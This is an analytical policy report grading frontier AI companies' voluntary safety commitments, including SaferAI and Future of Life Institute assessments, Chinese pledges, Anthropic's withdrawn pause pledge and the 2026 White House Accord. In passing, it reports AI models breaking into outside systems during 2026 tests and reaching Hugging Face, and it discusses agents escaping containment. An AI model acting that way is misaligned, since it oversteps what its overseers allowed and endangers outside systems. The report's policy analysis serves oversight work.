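Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI graded all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. They based most of the criteria on how industries such as nuclear power and aviation manage risk. One criterion is whether the company states the greatest risk it is willing to accept. The researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving less credit for "we may" than for "we will". They gave equal weight to four subjects: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible.

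The median framework scored 18%, with Cohere's lowest at 8% and Anthropic's highest at 34%. These scores look low partly because the researchers compared a new industry with others that have had decades of practice. A fairer benchmark is a framework that matches the best AI company on each criterion, which would score 54%, three times the median.

The gap was widest on responsibility, where a company that copied the best answers would score 75% but the median company scored 20%. Appointing a senior risk officer requires no scientific breakthrough, yet the median score for doing so was zero. Analysing risks may be harder, since even copying the best answers would earn a company only 39%. Organisers of a minimum-practice scheme could therefore start with the responsibilities that at least one company already assigns.

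The Future of Life Institute had a panel of seven experts grade nine companies instead of scoring them against a checklist. The experts read evidence about each company, decided for themselves how much weight to give each piece, and gave the company a letter grade in six areas, including safety frameworks. The institute published the average grades but kept each expert's grades confidential.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues' score, 2025 | Future of Life Institute's framework grade, 2026 |
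|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Meta | 21% | C− |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The same companies lead both assessments. The assessments rank Google DeepMind and Meta in opposite orders, but only one percentage point separates the two companies in the first column. Stelling and colleagues marked Google DeepMind down for vague phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". They also assessed Anthropic's policy before its major revision in February 2026, whereas the panel considered the revised version.

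Neither assessment shows whether a company's practices work. SaferAI graded documents at face value, so a company could score well by promising an audit, even if it then hired a poor auditor. The experts considered more than documents. Z.ai and Alibaba had not published frameworks, but the experts gave each a D−, partly because both have dedicated safety teams. SaferAI disclosed a possible conflict of interest, having helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%.

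### Pledges in China

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards and fix weaknesses promptly. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new version in July 2025 added a promise to assess how people might misuse AI in "frontier fields", and that five more companies signed.

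Some of these commitments were already compulsory in China. Since August 2023, Chinese regulations have required AI services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment before release. Those assessments mainly cover content and ordinary security, so the commitment to look for dangerous misuse went beyond them.

It is hard to tell whether the companies have kept these promises. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or help with hacking, but it has not published the results. None of the Chinese companies that joined the Seoul commitments, 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu, published a framework. They could have started from the detailed framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, released in July 2025 for other developers to adopt.

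### Which promises companies kept

Companies' compliance with their White House promise to share information fell as the task became more demanding. All 16 had joined a forum for sharing information, because they belonged to a consortium set up by the US government's standards agency. Wang and colleagues found evidence that nine shared information with other companies and that seven belonged to a forum that shared information about risks. They credited only OpenAI and Anthropic with sharing non-public information with the government. The others may have done so privately, but joining a consortium was the easiest of these steps to take and to prove.

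The Seoul commitments followed the same pattern. Publishing a framework was a specific task with a deadline, and 60% of the signatories did it, though some were late. The companies also promised to define the point at which a risk would become intolerable, clearly enough to tell whether a model had passed it. This was harder, and companies could fudge it more easily. All twelve frameworks scored below 25% for stating how much risk the company would accept.

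Expense and effort probably explain much of the difference. A few people can write a policy in weeks or months, whereas guarding model weights against skilled attackers requires continuing expense and can slow research. Market incentives matter too. Every company in the White House study published information about what its models could do, which also advertises them.

A deadline seems to help companies keep commitments, though the evidence is limited. More than half of the frameworks that companies had published or announced by late 2025 dated from that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). This is consistent with a rush to meet the February deadline, and xAI's decision to publish a draft suggests that it felt some pressure to have something ready. The White House commitments had no deadline for reporting progress. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies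 publish a progress report six months after signing a commitment.

**Outside tracking** made it easy to see which companies had not kept their Seoul commitment to publish a framework. Nvidia moved from METR's list of companies without a framework to its list of those with one, but nobody has shown that the tracking caused this. Mistral and five others remained on the list of companies without one. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) sets out three conditions for accountability that may explain why: outsiders must be able to observe what a company does, a competent body must be able to demand an explanation, and that body must be able to impose consequences. METR's list met the first condition for one promise, but no body had the power to demand an explanation or impose consequences.

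The commitment to publish a framework was specific, cheap to keep, dated and easy to track, while the commitment to protect model weights was none of these. These features tend to occur together, so two schemes cannot show which matters most. A scheme that attached a deadline and an outside check to an expensive practice would be a much better test.

### The withdrawn pledge to pause

Companies can also withdraw a promise before anyone finds out whether they would have kept it. Anthropic promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. METR's *Published company policies* records several revisions to the policy before version 3.0, which removed the unconditional pledge in February 2026. Anthropic no longer wanted to stop alone while less careful companies continued, so the delays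 it still promises depend on what its competitors do.

The Future of Life Institute's panel criticized the companies' policies, although it gave Anthropic's revised policy the highest grade. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Panel members also said that Google DeepMind had effectively abandoned its earlier pause commitments, that Meta had weakened its own and that OpenAI had allowed itself to relax its requirements if competitors did. They thought this encouraged a race to the bottom. The institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the change to its policy.

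In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made parts of their policies depend on what competitors did, so Anthropic did not start the trend. But Anthropic's strict promise had been evidence that a leading developer could accept a strict rule. Without that promise, its rivals no longer have to explain why they will not do the same.

On a literal reading, the Seoul agreement lets a company weaken even its strongest promise without breaking the agreement. Signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their chosen thresholds. But the text also allows companies to change their approaches to all the commitments, including this one, as long as they tell the public and give reasons. Anthropic announced and explained its revision.

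As far as is publicly known, Anthropic withdrew the pledge before it had ever required a pause. The episode is therefore evidence of how long a promise lasts, not of whether a company keeps it when doing so requires a sacrifice. The evidence on how long promises last is discouraging, because pausing requires a greater sacrifice as competition intensifies.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both said they would support the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, each would do so only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms all could verify. None committed to pausing first, or said exactly what would trigger the pause and what would end it.

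Nine months after withdrawing its pledge, Anthropic decided to delay its next model, although no promise required it to. This is evidence that a company can do more than its written commitments require, as well as less. But Anthropic chose when to delay and for how long, whereas the old pledge might have forced it to stop at a worse time and for much longer.

### Whether the companies would have acted anyway

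A company may have kept a commitment without changing its behavior. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, told MIT Technology Review in 2024 that it was unclear what the commitments had changed, or whether companies would have taken the same measures without them. The White House study, which he later helped to write, does not settle this because it has no scores from before the companies signed and none for companies that never signed.

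The creation of the Frontier Model Forum is one of the more plausible effects of the White House commitments. Companies promised to establish or join a body for sharing safety practices, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum after they had signed. However, they may already have been planning it and could have written the commitment to match their plans. Bommasani also doubted that working through a non-profit the companies funded was in the spirit of the promise, though he thought it could help competitors share information they would otherwise withhold.

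Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed safety policies before the Seoul summit, so their promise there to publish one required little or nothing new, as *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows. The other nine companies published theirs after the summit. For companies such as Naver and Cohere, which were under less scrutiny than the three leaders, the promise may well have been why they wrote one.

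The nine companies without earlier policies published much weaker frameworks. In Stelling and colleagues' grading, they averaged 16%, compared with 29% for the three companies that had earlier policies. Magic, Naver and Cohere scored lowest. The Seoul commitments may have caused these nine companies to publish, but their frameworks were fairly thin. Even a thin framework could be useful, because outsiders can criticise it and compare it with the next version.

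Companies that did not sign the Seoul commitments offer only a weak comparison. Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed nor published a safety framework, but two companies are too few to prove anything, and both face different laws and customers from most signatories. By 2025, companies could also see that the EU and California were going to require safety frameworks from large developers, so some would probably have written one that year even if they had promised nothing at Seoul.

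The organisers of a new scheme could make this question much easier to answer. When a company joins, it could state which of the minimum practices it already follows and show an assessor the evidence. The assessor could check again a year later to see what had changed. If all the participants had followed a practice from the start, the organisers would know that it was too easy.

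## Judging a current scheme: the White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no provision for recording what each company was already doing when it signed, so its effects will be hard to measure. It is still worth judging because several leading American developers signed it and have since attached dates to it. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) and the chip maker Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. President Trump also signed it. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general, and the subtitle, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", describes the contents better.

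### What the companies signed

The text is only 308 words long, by the count in AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. The signatories write that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, and that this starts with four "layers of controls and audits" at each company that trains and deploys frontier models:

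1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and their alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The areas to watch include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company also ensures that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team.** It makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work and that somebody fixes any problems.
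3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator.** This outsider assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. **An independent committee of the board of directors.** It oversees the work, receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They add that it may eventually make sense to turn the four steps into laws or regulations.

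A former official of the US committee that reviews foreign investments for national security risks objects to the accord's verbs. The official negotiated binding agreements with companies, and Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* explains that any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody could prove that a company had broken a promise worded that way. The companies use "will" only when they promise to meet. The criticism is fair to the sentence that introduces the four layers, but it overlooks a later one, in which the signatories say that each company is "committed to doing this" whether or not a law requires it. The bigger problem is that it is unclear what "this" obliges a company to do.

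The first layer goes further than the 2023 White House commitments, whose promise to test for dangers applied only to major public releases. Because it covers training as well as deployment, it should apply even to a research model that the company never intends to release. But a contractor's test of a finished model is neither training nor deployment in the usual sense, so a company could argue that it did not have to monitor the tests in which Irregular's customers had accidents. The promise about hacking does not have this gap, but it describes a result instead of an action, and no auditor could confirm in advance that a company would keep it.

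None of the four layers requires a company to tell victims about an incident, protect its model weights or publish a safety framework.

### The December deadlines

The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met members of the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force Trump announced in October. The White House published a statement on X afterwards. The table gives the dates in that statement, as CNA (2026) and Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) quoted it.

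| Date | What the companies will do, according to the White House | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" | "Agreed to" |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal technical controls in place, with "a roadmap and timeline" | "Agreed to" |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for their internal controls | "Committed to" |
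| January 31, 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance with the Accord | "Will aim to" |

Some news reports made these promises sound firmer than they are. The News International reported in *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) that the board committees "must" meet by the end of January. The companies promised only to aim for that date, so one that tried to meet it and failed would not have broken its promise.

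The dates also come in an awkward order. Each company has to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so the auditor may at first have no agreed standard to apply. The board committee may hold its first review on the day the standards are due, when it could confirm little more than that they exist. The companies have a deadline for announcing a timeline for the technical controls, but none for having the controls working.

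The December wording also changes the auditor's job. Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. An auditor hired "to monitor model safety" might only test models and never examine the controls. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's four outside assessors will not check whether the company follows its own safety practices. OpenAI's agreements with them might therefore satisfy the December statement but not the Accord.

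"Minimum internal standards" could mean that each company writes its own, which may produce six different minimums, or that the six agree on a single set, which would create minimum practices in the full sense. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and stressed the need for standards for auditing their controls, which gives some reason to expect a single set. Working through the Forum could also involve Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to it but did not sign the Accord.

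The government's next opportunity to comment on progress comes soon after the last deadline. The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring (2026). Counting from the October 4 announcement, the report is due around February 1. The task force isn't required to say which companies met their dates, but it could do so with very little effort.

### An assessment

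| Question | Finding in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| How specific are the internal controls? | Poor. The text lists subjects to monitor but no action, frequency or record. |
| How specific is the internal team? | Partial. An outsider could confirm that a team exists, but not whether it can stop a test. |
| How specific is the external audit? | Partial. There is a date for hiring an auditor, but no minimum access and no definition of "independent". |
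| How specific is the board committee? | Partial. It has a clear task, but companies only "will aim" to hold the first meeting. |
| Who is missing? | Microsoft, Amazon, every developer outside the United States, and the companies that test models. |
| Does any promise depend on the others? | No. |
| What do companies have to publish? | A roadmap and timeline for technical controls, but no audit results. |
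| Who checks? | Each company's own team, the auditor it hires and its own board. |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing under the Accord itself. Regulators, courts or customers might act. |

**Missing companies.** Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting without signing, as did executives from the chip maker AMD and the software company Palantir, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon both signed the 2023 commitments and have safety frameworks, so they are the obvious companies to recruit next. But the Accord has no procedure for admitting new participants. It also does not use Nvidia's power as a chip supplier, because Nvidia's promises concern its own models.

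**Independent promises.** *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) reports that Trump told reporters the companies would "be policing each other". The Accord gives them no way to do this, since no company has a right to inspect another or see its audit. If one company breaks its promises, the others must still keep theirs, but each has very little assurance that the others will comply. The regular meetings may provide some assurance if the companies use them to compare audit results.

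**Consequences.** The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the Accord imposes no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance and creates no government certification. The missing penalties matter less if other laws apply. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, writes that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break their public promises. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force, which is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. He is therefore well placed to notice a missed deadline. He would still need a specific false statement, such as a false claim to have hired an external auditor,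 and the December dates make such a statement more likely.

### Applying the four tests

The Accord does best on coverage, at least for accidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all signed it, and models from all four got into outside systems during tests in 2026. Better controls at those companies would probably have prevented many of that year's known break-ins. Coverage is much weaker against theft or deliberate misuse, which are weakest-link problems. Crowell & Moring also point out that the signatories claim to speak for companies "deploying" frontier models, which far outnumber those training them, and that nobody knows whether the deploying companies will follow the Accord.

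It is too early to know whether the Accord has changed anyone's behaviour. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on severe AI risks, finds that the four commitments do not seem to go much further than what frontier developers had already promised. For example, more than two weeks before they signed, Anthropic and OpenAI had pledged to admit embedded evaluators. If either company announces in January that it has an external auditor, that will be weak evidence that the Accord changed its behaviour.

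Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia will provide better evidence. AI Central claims that every signatory already operates all four layers. That may be true on paper, but Meta and xAI got poor grades for their safety frameworks, so both still have plenty to improve. For instance, giving an auditor access to xAI's internal records would be a noticeable change, while a contract for a few days of testing before each release would not.

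It is also too early to say whether the Accord reduces harm to others, though past accidents suggest what it might do. The second and fourth layers address the kind of failure that preceded the July break-in, when OpenAI's leaders did not understand the warning signs one of its teams had seen. A team with the authority to get problems fixed, reporting to a board committee, might have stopped the tests before the models reached Hugging Face. The layers would have helped less in the Irregular cases, where the developers did not know anything was wrong. Sanger observes that companies discovered nearly all of the recent cases only afterwards. Earlier discovery depends on the technical controls, for which the companies have so far promised a timeline.

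The public will be able to see only some breaches. The companies agreed to announce their roadmaps, so on January 1 anyone can check whether all six have done so. They did not agree to name their auditors or describe what the auditors may examine. They also do not have to publish the results (PYMNTS, *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*). Unless the companies or the White House volunteer more, the public will have to take the companies' word that they met the other three milestones. No deadline had passed by early December, so it is not known what would follow a breach.

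### How supporters and critics read it

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the Accord "a significant positive step" and said it should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended. He also called it only a start. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also signed it, but wrote two months later that only a law could ensure widespread compliance. The signatories evidently disagree about how much a voluntary agreement can achieve.

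Londono considers the Accord positive in many ways, partly because it is flexible, but thinks the government's role remains unclear. The National Law Review makes a similar case for flexibility. Regulators know less than developers about how frontier systems work, and detailed technical rules could soon be obsolete, whereas banking and health care already use independent testing of companies' controls. These are good reasons to let companies choose their technical controls, but not to let them keep the audit results private, since a duty to publish results would not go out of date when the technology changed.

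The strongest evidence that the accord had an immediate effect concerns the government's attitude to outside evaluators. Trump administration officials had been suspicious of the groups best able to evaluate AI models because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. Its supporters generally favour slower AI development. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) describes the president's endorsement of outside evaluators as a shift in the administration's position. This may make it easier for companies to hire evaluators and for Congress to require them. Some suspicion may remain, however. AI Central reports that the Federal Trade Commission planned to demand information from METR, which had investigated several of the 2026 incidents, as well as from OpenAI and Anthropic.

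Critics mostly object that the companies are supervising themselves. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called this "a recipe for disaster", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 commitments, told Sanger that the drafters knew voluntary pledges would not be enough, which was why President Biden followed them with an executive order that Trump later overrode. Buchanan has advised Anthropic and other companies, so he is not a complete outsider, but he is also criticizing his own work. His criticism is more persuasive than Warren's because the patchy record of the 2023 commitments supports it.

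Sanger credits the Accord with one advance over the Biden agreement. He writes that the companies agreed to embed outside experts who could blow the whistle if something was going wrong. But the Accord requires only an external auditor or evaluator, and a company could comply by bringing one in for a few weeks a year.

AI Central raises a different concern, that the signatories have written the rules for everyone else. In its view, the Accord is valuable to them because of the sentence about future laws. If Congress copies the four layers, the six companies will already comply, while smaller developers will have to pay to set up audits and board committees. This is possible, but there is little sign of it so far, and the FRONTIER Act predates the Accord. AI Central also says that the Accord commits the signatories to less than any of them had publicly demanded. That is truer of Anthropic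 and OpenAI than of Meta, which had not joined the September call to slow down.

The Center for AI Safety suggests that the promise to meet regularly could be the most important part of the Accord, if it has the same effect as the antitrust waiver Amodei had requested. It probably does not, because the Accord cannot stop private plaintiffs from suing, and Crowell & Moring warn that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns. The president's signature might still make federal officials less likely to bring an antitrust case.

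### Three changes of wording

The signatories could make the Accord much easier to check without adding a fifth layer. They could first replace the promise to "ensure" that models do not hack other systems with a promise to do something:

> Before any training run or test in which an AI agent acts without a person approving each step, the company will confirm that the agent can reach only approved systems, and will keep a record of the check. This includes tests that contractors run.

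An auditor could compare the records with a list of the tests. The check would add little time, but narrowing the promise is a more serious drawback. The new promise would not cover products customers already use, and a company whose agent escaped by an unexpected route could say that it had kept its word. The signatories could keep the original sentence as a statement of purpose if they made clear that auditors would judge them on the new one.

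The third layer needs a definition of independence and a duty to publish:

> Each year, an auditor with no other significant business with the company will test whether these controls work. The auditor will publish its conclusions and a list of anything it requested that the company withheld.

Any of the six could easily afford such an audit, but finding qualified auditors would be harder. The rule would probably exclude Accenture from auditing Anthropic, because the two have a joint business group, and few other organisations have the necessary skills. New Californian laws set up a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring, and the companies could use it to decide who qualifies. To avoid helping attackers, the auditor would also need to withhold the details of a weak control until the company had fixed it, and the company might delay the fix.

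The last change concerns the board committee, which companies "will aim" to convene by the end of January:

> The committee will meet by January 31, 2027, and every three months after that. Within 14 days of each meeting, it will publish whether the company complies with each of the four layers and, if it does not, when it expects to.

Anyone could use these statements to compile a list of the six signatories that showed their conduct, and no new organisation would have to maintain it. The statements would add to directors' legal risk, so their lawyers would probably press them to say as little as possible, and some directors might avoid asking questions whose answers they would have to publish. A strict committee would also make its company look worse than a competitor with a lenient one, unless all six companies had first agreed on the same minimum standards.
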